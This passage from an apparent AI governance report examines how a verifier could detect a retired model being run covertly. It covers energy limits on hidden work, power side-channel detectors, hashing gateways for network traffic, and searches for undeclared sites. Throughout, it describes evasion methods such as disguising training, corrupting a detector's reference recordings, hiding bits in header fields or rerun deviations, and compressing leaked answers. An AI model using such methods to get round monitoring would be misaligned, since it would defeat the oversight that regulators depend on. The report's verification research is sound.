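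The last condition narrows the overhead band from 41.2 watts to 31.3 watts, because a chip that is busy throughout the period cannot have the low overhead of a cold chip. Most of the remaining β of 0.059 comes from overhead. If a trusted instrument measured the overhead directly, β would fall to 0.030.

### A machine with no declared work

An idle machine has no declared work, so h is zero and only the overhead part of the energy limit remains:

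41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion operations per second) ≈ 0.26

If the verifier accepts every idle reading in the 41.2-watt band, it cannot rule out hidden work equal to about a quarter of the chip's rated capacity. This is an upper limit calculated from the paper's figures, not an experimental result. To reach it, the operator would need a chip that multiplied zeros while its power overhead stayed at the level of a card that had not yet started a program, which is probably impossible.

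Rerunning work doesn't help here because there is no work to rerun, but the verifier can narrow the definition of idle. The table applies the same calculation to different rules and to both figures for how much energy hidden work uses.

| What the agreement allows | Width of the accepted band | Hidden work, if it multiplies zeros | Hidden work, if it runs language-model layers |
|---|---|---|---|
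| Any idle state | 41.2 W | 26% of capacity | 5% |
| Only a card with a program and data loaded | 31.3 W | 20% | 4% |
| Only a card with no program loaded | 6.3 W | 4% | 0.8% |
| No power | 0 W | None | None |

The 6.3-watt band extends 5% above and below the lowest idle reading, 62.9 watts. It is optimistic because it assumes that every card gives this reading when no program is loaded.

Banning loaded programs could also let the meter reveal a model that is loaded but not in use. An operator has to keep the model's weights in the accelerators' memory to answer questions quickly. The A100 drew at least 73.4 watts with a program and data loaded, while this rule would allow only 66 watts. An operator might reduce the difference by lowering the clock speed, which Lei and colleagues found saves power on inactive cards, but this would also slow the model's answers.

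The wider band leaves room for a useful amount of work. Sixteen A100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold the example model. Within the 41.2-watt band, each card could do up to 16 trillion operations per second if each operation took as much energy as in the language-model layers, for a total of about 260 trillion. An ordinary model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process each token (a word or part of a word), so the example model needs about a trillion per token. The cards could therefore process at most about 260 tokens per second. The real figure would probably be much lower, because producing text also requires repeatedly fetching the weights from memory, which takes extra energy. Even a tenth of that maximum would be enough for a few people who wanted a dangerous model's advice, though it would be too slow for a company with a million customers.

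The verifier should also check every reading, not just the daily total. An extra 41.2 watts over a whole day comes to about one kilowatt-hour. If the verifier checked only the total, an operator could use that energy to run the card at 300 watts above idle for more than three hours a day. A meter that records power every second would show this immediately.

### What could change with better measurements

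These figures come mainly from a single card, and newer accelerators may have wider or narrower idle bands. Kimpson and colleagues could not fix the clock speed on the cluster they used, so they had to estimate the effect of voltage. An operator who can change the voltage could probably hide more than their figures suggest.

They also read the energy from a counter inside the chip, which a verifier could not trust on a suspect's machine. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so they used the 5% margin from Nvidia's documentation for much older chips. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) compared Nvidia's built-in power sensor with an external meter on more than 70 GPUs and proposed a standard procedure for getting accurate readings from the sensor. The procedure is useful for an internal auditor, but a regulator or a rival state needs a separate meter on the power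 cable.

The calculation of β assumes a perfect meter. A real external meter would have some calibration error and would also measure fans and losses in the power supply, both of which would widen the overhead band. But Kimpson and colleagues used only total energy. A verifier could learn more from how power changes from moment to moment, which may also help identify the kind of work the hardware is doing.

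### Metering a whole building

Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre, whereas measuring each chip precisely could mean redesigning the servers to fit thousands of sensors. A building's meter also covers machines the operator left off its list, as long as they use the same supply.

The drawback is that a meter measuring a whole site's power can miss a few chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, or 26 with cooling. Common billing meters are accurate to between 0.1% and 0.5%. In a 30-megawatt data centre, that is an error of 30 to 150 kilowatts, so even the best of these meters could miss the sixteen chips. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, report that computing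 equipment accounts for at most about 90% of a site's power. At least about 3 megawatts would therefore go to cooling and other equipment, and this share can change with the weather.

Noticing a sudden change in load is easier than interpreting the total load. Parshall examined a substation meter with a load of about 1 megawatt. During the day, ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts, larger than the 26-kilowatt jump from sixteen H100s starting up. At night, that jump would have been seven to eight times the background variation. An operator could avoid detection by starting the machines during a busy afternoon and leaving them on.

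Combining meters works better. The power entering a building should equal the sum of the readings on all the circuits inside, apart from small losses, so any larger difference points to an unmetered circuit. Using data from the Caltech campus, Parshall found that this difference normally varied by only 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts. An extra 26 kilowatts would stand out even during the day. This is a good way to find a hidden cable or an undeclared rack of servers, but it cannot reveal hidden work on a server that has its own meter and legitimate work to do, because the readings still add up.

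The inner meters have to cover everything, or harmless equipment will look suspicious. Richart and colleagues measured their cluster at the racks in one test and at the main supply rails in a later one, with the same power limit on each chip. The average was 274.4 kilowatts at the racks and 291.9 kilowatts at the rails. The difference is slightly more than sixteen H100s would draw, but it arose only because the rails also powered cooling fans and extra network equipment, and the two kinds of instrument recorded power differently.

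A shared meter creates a further problem because the idle machines' allowances add up. If each of 400 idle cards may vary by 41.2 watts, the meter has to allow a variation of about 16.5 kilowatts. Within that allowance, an operator could run the example model at full speed on sixteen cards by keeping the rest at their lowest idle power. Kimpson and colleagues have not yet extended β to many chips, but this sum shows why each retired server needs its own meter. A server with eight idle cards would have an allowance of only about 330 watts, and putting it into full use would add several kilowatts. If the operator can spare the machines, putting them all on one circuit and switching it off is simpler still.

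## Telling what a chip is doing from its electrical signals

A chip's power use rises and falls in different patterns during training, inference and idling, so a verifier can learn more from these patterns than from total energy use. Four studies from June to November 2026 tested how well the patterns reveal what a chip is doing. Only some of their results apply to a retired model that returns to service, because the studies focused mainly on detecting hidden training, and such a model would mostly run inference.

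### Why training and inference look different

Training repeats the same three-part step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software works out how much each weight contributed to the errors. A part of the software called the optimizer then adjusts the weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a page of text therefore takes about three times as much computation as reading it.

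The update is the easiest part to recognise. The chip's arithmetic units are busy multiplying during the two passes, but during the update the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this dip distinguishes training more than any other feature does.

Large training runs also have a slower rhythm. Thousands of chips compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites measurements in which power drops by about 30% during each exchange. Because the chips pause together, the whole building's power rises and falls with them.

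Unlike training, inference has no backward pass or weight update. When a model reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip fetches the weights from memory again for each token, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Servers handle many users' requests together and let requests join and leave at every step, so the chip's activity has no steady rhythm.

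| Activity | What limits its speed | Typical power pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Arithmetic, then memory during the update | High, with regular dips |
| Reading a prompt | Arithmetic | Short bursts of high power |
| Generating tokens | Memory | Lower, with irregular changes |
| Idling | Nothing | Low and fairly steady |

### Counters inside the chip

Nvidia's chips report their own power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The runs included training, inference and other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then built a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, which correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time.

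The detector also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers left one type of GPU out of the examples, the detector classified ordinary work on that type correctly more than 99% of the time. It did much worse when all the examples came from a single type, especially a consumer card.

Even with 98% accuracy, the detector would raise many false alarms in continuous monitoring. It mistook about 3% of other work for training, so a verifier who checked one chip every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, would get about 88 false alarms a day. In practice, the errors would probably cluster around a few unusual jobs, but the verifier would still need a rule for ignoring isolated alarms.

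Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguises meant to make training look like other work. In each of five rounds, they devised new disguises and then retrained the detector on them. The detector caught every disguise it had examples of. The hardest cases came in the last round, when the disguises exploited knowledge of how the previous detector worked. The detector caught only 43% to 87% of these when it was retrained without examples of that kind. This kind of detector therefore depends on the verifier anticipating what an operator might try.

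Rahman and Tajdari argue that measuring energy favours the verifier in the long run, because an operator can spread out the extra energy that training needs but cannot avoid using it. That is true if the chip always does its arithmetic the same way, but the energy per operation on an A100 varies several-fold with the number format, so high energy use alone does not prove that a chip is training.

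The larger problem is that the operator controls the software that reads these counters. Gargiulo and Kulp note that this software could invent the readings or replay a recording of permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed messages to the verifier, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Until the hardware offers those protections, the counters are a cheap tool for an internal auditor but give only weak evidence to a regulator who distrusts the operator.

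### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by measuring the current from outside. They used a Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around a cable and senses the magnetic field of the changing current inside it. They clamped it around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work. Seventeen language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each ran inference and three kinds of training ten times. The other 250 recordings covered 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. The detector first decided whether a recording showed AI work and, if it did, then decided whether that work was training or inference. It was 97% accurate on models that were not among its examples.

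The detector did not need high-speed equipment. Most of the useful signal from AI work lay below about 20,000 cycles a second, and the detector performed almost as well with 1/256 of the readings. Slower instruments are cheaper and probably reveal less about the operator's secrets.

Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four methods. They tested the detector on each method after it had learned from the other three. It caught three of the methods at least 99% of the time, but caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time because that method's updates changed only a few weights and ended quickly. Adding a rule that checks for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

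The external probe gives better evidence than the counters because faking its readings would require physically tampering with it or greatly changing the chip's workload. But somebody has to install and protect it, and probably keep watching the site. All the recordings came from a single card, so a verifier would have to test the detector on other hardware before relying on it.

### The rhythm of a whole building

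Fitting a probe to every card in a large data centre would be expensive. Kimpson and colleagues examined whether one meter on the building's supply could detect a large training run. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated a data centre's power draw.

The method looks for the once-a-second rhythm of training. This rhythm speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so it can't be tracked for long at one fixed frequency. The software divides a five-minute record into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then finds the strongest path through these frequencies from piece to piece, with a penalty for every jump in frequency. Researchers developed this technique for sonar and also use it to search for gravitational waves.

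In the simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute record. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would largely hide the rhythm, because the rise and fall would cancel out.

Of eight ways to hide training, only one seriously weakened the method. In its most effective form, it hid training in 73% of the five-minute records, but over a full day the verifier still caught 87% of the runs hidden this way. In experiments with a small language model, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train the model equally well. Whether large models would require the same increase is unknown.

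An operator could also smooth the building's power with batteries. Some data centres may install batteries anyway to protect the electricity grid, so their presence would not prove bad intent. The verifier could put a second meter between the batteries and the chips.

This method is of little use for finding a retired model. Inference usually lacks the rhythm that the method detects, so the method would probably miss the model even if the whole building were serving it. Large batches of inference on a regular schedule are an exception, and Kimpson and colleagues list them as a possible cause of false alarms. Small jobs are also a problem, because the main training run in their simulations always used at least 20% of the AI equipment's peak power, far more than sixteen chips would use in a large data centre.

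### A detector that learns only the declared work

A verifier can also ask whether a chip is doing what the operator declared. The detector then needs no examples of forbidden work or of disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this approach with a probe on one H200. It works in four steps:

1. **Reference.** The verifier records the chip's current while the operator runs each kind of declared work. In the test, this was generating tokens, reading prompts and idling. Software cuts the recordings into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, which capture the shape of the signal but not its overall size.
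2. **Score.** The software builds 500 random decision trees from these windows. Each tree repeatedly picks one of the 25 numbers and a random cut-off, and splits the windows into two groups. An unusual window ends up alone after only a few splits, while a typical one takes many. The fewer splits a new window needs on average, the higher its score.
3. **Threshold.** The verifier scores a separate set of recordings of declared work and sets the threshold so that 5% of those windows exceed it.
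4. **Alarm.** The detector scores a new five-second window every second. An alarm starts when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, and ends after five in a row do not.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. On the test day, the recordings of declared inference contained 188 complete episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all of them. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the rest, the median delay was 3 seconds, roughly the time three new windows take to arrive. In separate tests of five kinds of disguise, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training.

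The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. It raised none during the roughly 28 minutes of inference, but a test that short is statistically compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour.

The single false alarm occurred during 8.35 hours of idling. At that rate, a site with 400 idle cards would have about 1,150 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even a tenth as many false alarms a day would overwhelm a small team of inspectors. They could investigate only alarms that last or recur, but they would then miss brief use.

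An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike what its operator declared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and its score could not distinguish that work from training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation. The operator may have forgotten to declare a maintenance test.

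### Noisy and silent failures

The detector's accuracy depends on the quality of its reference, which the verifier has to record on the operator's machine. Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is incomplete or includes forbidden work. The results depend on whether the error affects the recordings used to train the trees, those used to set the threshold, or both.

| Fault in the reference | Effect on declared work | Effect on hidden training |
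|---|---|---|
| None | One alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes caught |
| Idling missing from both sets | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Most episodes began during an existing alarm |
| Idling missing from the learning set only | No alarms | All 188 episodes missed |
| Training makes up about 5% of the threshold set | Fewer alarms than normal | The best-hidden run missed completely |

When idling was missing from both the learning set and the threshold set, the detector was useless, but the fault was obvious. When idling was missing only from the learning set, the idle windows in the threshold set looked strange and scored highly. This pushed the threshold above the scores for hidden training, so the detector gave no alarms at all, which an inspector could easily mistake for good behaviour.

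An operator could cause a similar failure deliberately by running forbidden work while the verifier makes the reference. Inspectors should therefore watch the recordings as they are made and control what runs on the machine. They also need recordings from several days. In a smaller test, a reference from one four-minute period flagged 29% of token generation on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the same run.

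A verifier can check whether a monitor that raises no alarms is working by deliberately running a forbidden workload. Kimpson's working detector flagged every window of openly run training, while the silent one flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed the fault. But the test workload has to resemble what an operator might hide. With the corrupted threshold in the last row of the table, the detector flagged more than 99% of open training but missed the hidden run entirely.

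For a retired model, the right test case is the model itself answering a few questions. If the operator archived the model, the verifier could ask for this test before sealing the archive. If the operator has already deleted it, a model with the same architecture (the arrangement and sizes of its layers) but random weights might substitute well enough. Its output would be nonsense, but the chip would do the same kinds of operation in the same order.

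### A retired model on an idle machine

Applied to a retired model that is answering questions, the four detectors would respond very differently.

| Study | What it looks for | Likely response to the retired model |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training | No alarm, because it correctly rules out training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference or non-AI work | "Inference", which is a violation only if the operator declared none |
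| Kimpson and colleagues | The rhythm of a large training run | No alarm |
| Kimpson | Anything unlike the declared work | An alarm if the machine should be idle; unknown if it serves another model |

Any AI work on a machine declared idle contradicts the declaration, so the verifier does not have to identify the model. Even brief use should be detectable. If the example model generated 20 tokens a second, a 300-token answer would take 15 seconds, three times as long as the shortest episodes that Kimpson's detector caught.

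The evidence that this would work is good but indirect. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector distinguished AI work from other activities, including idling. When Kimpson used only token generation as the reference, the detector flagged every idle window, so the two signals clearly differ. Nobody in these studies did the reverse, training a detector only on idling and then running a language model.

That experiment would need somewhat better equipment. Kimpson's recorder had no filter to remove very fast fluctuations, which can appear in the data as false slower ones. This hardly matters during training, but when a chip is idle the false signal could be up to 13 times stronger than the real one. Idling was also less consistent than inference, with 9% of windows above the threshold on one day and 0.1% on another. The probe cannot measure steady current, so it would probably miss a model that is loaded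 but not in use. The verifier should therefore install an ordinary power meter beside the probe.

### A retired model on a machine that serves another

If the operator has declared that the old machines now serve a newer model, a retired model running on them would do the same kinds of work as the declared one, reading prompts and generating tokens. None of the four studies measured whether a detector could identify the substitution.

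The designs of these studies left little chance of finding out whether electrical signals can distinguish one model from another. Gargiulo and Kulp gave the inference recordings of all 17 models the same label and tested the detector on unfamiliar models, so the detector did well by ignoring differences between models. Kimpson used a single model, with only 168 million parameters, for all the AI work. Kimpson's scores for declared and undeclared work were also close, at 0.39 to 0.68 and 0.66 to 0.71 respectively. If training scores only slightly higher than declared inference, another model's inference might not score higher at all.

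Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, which distinguishes families of models during inference with 87% to 93% accuracy. It reads detailed counters for each small program on the chip, which makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. That slowdown may be acceptable for a short inspection with the operator's co-operation, but not for continuous monitoring.

The closest test using power comes from security research into how an attacker could spy on a model. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, recorded the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40 seven times a second while it ran eight published language models. From two minutes of data, their detector identified the model's family with 89% accuracy on average, and did about as well when other programs were running on the same card. Within one family of four models, it identified the right one every time.

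These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Half of the eight models belonged to one family, so a detector that always guessed that family would have been right 50% of the time. The four models that the tested detector separated perfectly also differed in their number of layers or attention heads (parts of a layer that work in parallel), so they did noticeably different amounts of work. All eight models were small by current standards. The detector also had examples of every model it might encounter, whereas a verifier would need recordings of the retired model from similar hardware.

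Other spying methods recover a model's architecture from magnetic or radio signals. Maia, Xiao and colleagues, in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, used a sensor at the GPU's power cable, and Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, used an antenna up to six metres away, even through a wall. On five consumer cards, the antenna system identified the number and types of layers with 97.6% accuracy and the layers' settings with 94.0%. It was not tested on models that run across several GPUs, as the example model would have to.

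Hardware and software also affected the signals. When Xiao and colleagues trained their system on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, its accuracy at identifying layers fell to about 70%. It fell to 67% when the same kinds of model ran on a different software library. An operator who updates its serving software might therefore trigger an alarm without changing the model. A verifier would need new reference recordings after every major update. Each recording session would give a dishonest operator another chance to corrupt the data.

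Measures that protect the operator's secrets can also remove the verifier's evidence. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, the company replied that customers with sensitive work should turn off the power and temperature readings. An external probe avoids this conflict only if the operator accepts that the probe may reveal some details of the model's design.

### Two models with the same architecture

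Architecture is often not enough to identify a model. A fine-tuned version normally has the same layers as the original, so the chip does the same operations in the same order with slightly different numbers. *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack* (2019) reports 96.5% accuracy at recognising architectures from power consumption, and 95.2% after the researchers mixed in modified versions of each. A method that tolerates such changes could help find derivative models, but it would be poor at distinguishing a retired model from a permitted close relative.

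A chip's power use depends partly on the numbers it multiplies, so in principle its electrical signals carry information about a model's weights. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues extracted weights from a two-layer image network by holding a probe close to the exposed chip. In an exploratory test, they also detected signals from a language model on a consumer GPU one metre away, through glass.

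Recovering a whole model this way is much harder. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. This attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method, but sometimes more than 150,000 to recover the exact weights of a simple network. With realistic noise, even the first layer took more than ten million recordings.

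A verifier has an easier task than a thief because it only has to recognise known weights, not extract them. If the verifier had a copy of the retired model and knew what text the chip was processing, it could calculate roughly how the signal should vary and compare that with the measured signal. But an operator who secretly runs the model will not reveal the text, and large GPUs do so many calculations at once that any one weight has a tiny effect on the signal. None of these studies included such a test on a large language model.

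Researchers could soon find out how well power distinguishes models of similar size. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their data, which include ten inference recordings for each of the 17 models on the same H200. Researchers could train a detector like Kimpson's on one model and check whether it flags the other 16. A convincing study would repeat this on different days, with different numbers of users and prompt lengths, since these might change the signal more than the choice of model does.

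Until someone does this, a verifier should not accept a normal-looking power signal as evidence that a busy server is running only the declared model. Rerunning the declared work would at least lower β, the limit the energy record places on hidden computing. The verifier has to examine the answers to learn which model is producing them.

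## Monitoring network traffic and searching for undeclared sites

A retired model that returns to service usually needs a network twice: to bring the weights to the accelerators, and to carry the answers to a user. Restoring the example model from another site fills a 10-gigabit-per-second link for about 800 seconds. Suppose the model then generates 1,000 tokens a second, enough for about fifty people at once. At roughly four bytes of text per token, it sends

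1,000 × 4 bytes = 4 kilobytes per second, or about 126 gigabytes a year.

A year of answers is therefore about an eighth the size of the weights, and sending them uses about three millionths of the link's capacity. This makes using the model much harder to notice in network traffic than moving its weights.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that services which send answers one token at a time wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. This would raise the year's traffic to over 6 terabytes, still a tiny share of the link's capacity. An operator with something to hide would compress the text instead. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression can shrink the text to less than one bit per token, or less than 4 gigabytes a year.

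The operator can also make the restoration less obvious by transferring the weights slowly. A transfer spread over 30 days needs only about 3 megabits per second, so a verifier should add up the incoming data over months as well as look for bursts.

Monitoring traffic at the site's boundary will not reveal weights that arrive on a physical drive or are already in the building. If an operator keeps its archive in the same data centre as its servers, restoring the model sends data only over internal cables. Traffic records are therefore useful only if the verifier knows what was in storage at the start and controls what people carry in. To stop people from removing chips, Scher and Thiergart propose jointly monitored entrances, which have a precedent in the START nuclear arms treaty. Drives would be harder to catch at these entrances because they are much easier to hide than servers.

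### Slowing the connection

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting connection speed to stop groups of chips from training a model together. They would divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips and let each group exchange only one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second with the outside in each direction. In their example, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary training requires each group to send and receive 131 gigabytes per second, while inference needs at most 85 kilobytes per second.

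At one megabit per second, restoring the example model would take about 93 days. The limit would delay legitimate model changes just as much, so Scher and Thiergart propose equipment that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. A verifier could check what the operator is loading at those times. Once the weights are in place, the limit would hardly restrict use of the model, because one megabit per second can carry more than 31,000 tokens a second.

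### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the boundary

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording a hash of all data that enters or leaves an AI data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes, but can later demand the data behind any of them. The equipment, which they call a Secure Gateway Device, covers every cable to the outside world:

1. A packet of data reaches the gateway, normally after the operator has removed the encryption that protects it on the internet.
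2. The gateway overwrites parts of the packet's header that a sender can choose freely. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them cannot carry a signal.
3. A separate processor computes a hash of the contents of a group of packets and sends it to the verifier, who records the time.
4. The operator stores the contents and notes which prompts and answers went into each hash.
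5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a secure facility, which reruns the work and checks that it produces the same hashes.

Step 2 is necessary because even trivial choices can carry messages. Someone contacting the data centre can send one bit with each connection by choosing between port 5000 and port 5001, two equally valid channel numbers. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day.

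The gateway replaces such choices with random numbers. To prevent either side from controlling these numbers, each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Passive optical splitters let both sides watch what the equipment sends. The splitters divide a beam of light without any electronics, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other could have tampered with. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that the gateway used the agreed random numbers.

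A hash of very little text would reveal the operator's secrets. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

Most of the gateway's parts already exist. Financial firms use programmable network taps, and other researchers have built header-scrubbing devices that handle 100 gigabits per second. The complete gateway is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues have run only a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Storage looks affordable. On pessimistic assumptions, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would need about €22.5 million of hard drives for a year's data, less than 1% of the data centre's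 cost. The proposal does not cover the secure facility in step 5 or guarding the site against hidden cables and radios.

### What an inspector would ask to see

At a site the operator has declared idle, the inspector would hardly need the reruns. Only declared maintenance data should cross the boundary, so the operator would have to explain any steady flow of hashes, even a small one.

If the old machines now serve a newer model, the inspector would first ask about incoming data. Each hash covers a known number of packets, so the number of hashes roughly measures the volume of data. With 150 full-sized packets per hash, restoring the example model would add about 4.4 million hashes. The operator should be able to say what each large transfer contained, and produce the data if challenged.

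The inspector would then challenge a random sample of outgoing hashes. If one covers an answer from the retired model and the operator claims that the newer model wrote it, the rerun will almost certainly give different text and a different hash. If the operator says that it has lost the data, it has broken the rule to keep it. The facility needs a copy of the declared model for this test but not of the retired one, so the method works even after the retired model has been deleted.

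The number of challenges a verifier needs depends on how heavily the operator uses the retired model. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of exposing false records if 0.1% of the records are false. If sixteen of a site's 100,000 accelerators run the retired model and produce a proportionate share of the traffic, the verifier needs about 19,000 challenges for a 95% chance. If only one answer in a million comes from the retired model, the verifier needs about three million challenges for the same chance.

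An operator could also hide the retired model's answers inside the newer model's. Reruns on different hardware can differ slightly, so the checker has to tolerate small deviations, and the operator can choose those deviations to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. They are concerned with stolen weights, because a cluster of 200,000 accelerators at full output could leak a terabyte in under three days. A small service would need more than a human lifetime to leak the weights, but it could easily leak answers. If a 300-token answer compresses to 300 bits, it fits inside 3,000 tokens of permitted text. The remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable, and Cankaya and colleagues cite software released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that does this for a large model.

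None of this detects a person who sits inside the building and reads the answers on a screen. Taps between servers might detect this, and Baker and colleagues propose them, but how to analyse the recorded data is still unsolved. The example model can also run on a single large server, and then its calculations never cross a cable between servers.

### Limiting what can leave

Preventing theft of the weights already gives developers a reason to restrict outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have taken more than that, whatever the method. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware that enforces a cap on outgoing data, based on the model's size, around the machines holding the weights. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the data that must leave.

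That assumption is weaker than it looks for a model in use. A cap that allows 126 gigabytes of answers a year would also let a thief take the whole example model in eight years, or in two if it were compressed to 4 bits per weight. But text compresses far better than weights do. If the operator compresses its answers to one bit per token, the same service fits under a cap of 4 gigabytes a year, and stealing the full file would take about 250 years. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests letting the most capable models give only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text.

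Another approach is to check a model's answers for hidden data. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues rerun the model with the same random choices and look for answers it would have been unlikely to give. Cankaya and colleagues interpret the results as showing that this slows the theft of model weights by a factor of more than 200. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend that every message leaving an inference server match an incoming request.

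These limits provide evidence about whether a retired model is being copied, but not about whether it is still running. Even RAND's cap of 400 kilobytes an hour would let out about 8,000 answers of 300 tokens each day. If the operator installed its cap only on the day of retirement, a copy may have left years earlier, so the verifier also has to consider machines elsewhere.

### Looking for a building

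Two broad surveys of verification methods, by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, discuss how one country might find another's undeclared computers. Baker and colleagues distinguish hidden work at known data centres from hidden data centres, because a verifier has to rule out both. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images, open sources, suppliers' documents and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, either because a determined operator could evade them or because they cover only part of the problem. Scher and Thiergart cover many of the same methods but put more trust in chip registries.

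Both surveys focus on large projects. A training run on 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart. The sixteen H100s that could run the example model draw at most 1/5,000 as much.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how much harder sites are to detect as they get smaller. The first four rows below follow its analysis, and the last applies it to the example model.

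| Number of H100s or equivalent | Power | What is visible from outside | Would satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 100 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | Yes, unless the operator hides it well |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Usually, if the operator does not hide it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Unlikely |
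| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container | No |
| 16 | 16–26 kW | Nothing unusual | No |

Cooling equipment is the main clue to an undeclared site. Only 3% of smaller commercial buildings in the United States have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a modest building is unusual. But a 100-chip site needs only packaged air conditioners, which 43% of American commercial buildings have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

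Infrared images have similar limits. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run constantly. But two servers give off about as much heat as ten domestic heaters, which would be hard to distinguish from the normal heat of an office block. An operator can also run them for just an afternoon, whereas a training run takes weeks or months.

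Electricity records are no better at this size. A continuous load of 100 kilowatts is common among the millions of American businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock equipment. Scher and Thiergart think that a state could probably hide even a training cluster of 5,000 chips, which needs about 6 megawatts, and that searching for buildings may work only above 50,000 chips. A state could also generate its own power, for example with the kind of reactor used on naval ships, which produces tens of megawatts or more.

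Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that satellites would probably not detect the heat of an underwater data centre except in shallow, calm water. The main obstacle to operating one is repairs. One of Meta's training runs on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, sixteen chips would run for about four months between interruptions, but an operator with only two servers does not need to hide them underwater. Teague and colleagues consider underground or disguised sites on land more likely even for large clusters.

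### Inspections and purchase records

An inspector in the right room can find a single server, so the difficulty is choosing the room. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States, not counting data centres and cryptocurrency mines, use enough electricity to hide sixteen chips. If an operator spread a secret training run over 130 of them, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A retired model needs only one site. The same 3,000 inspections would have a chance of about

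3,000 ÷ 235,000 = 1.3%

of finding it in a year. Random inspections therefore work against a large hidden project and are almost useless against a small one, unless a tip narrows the search.

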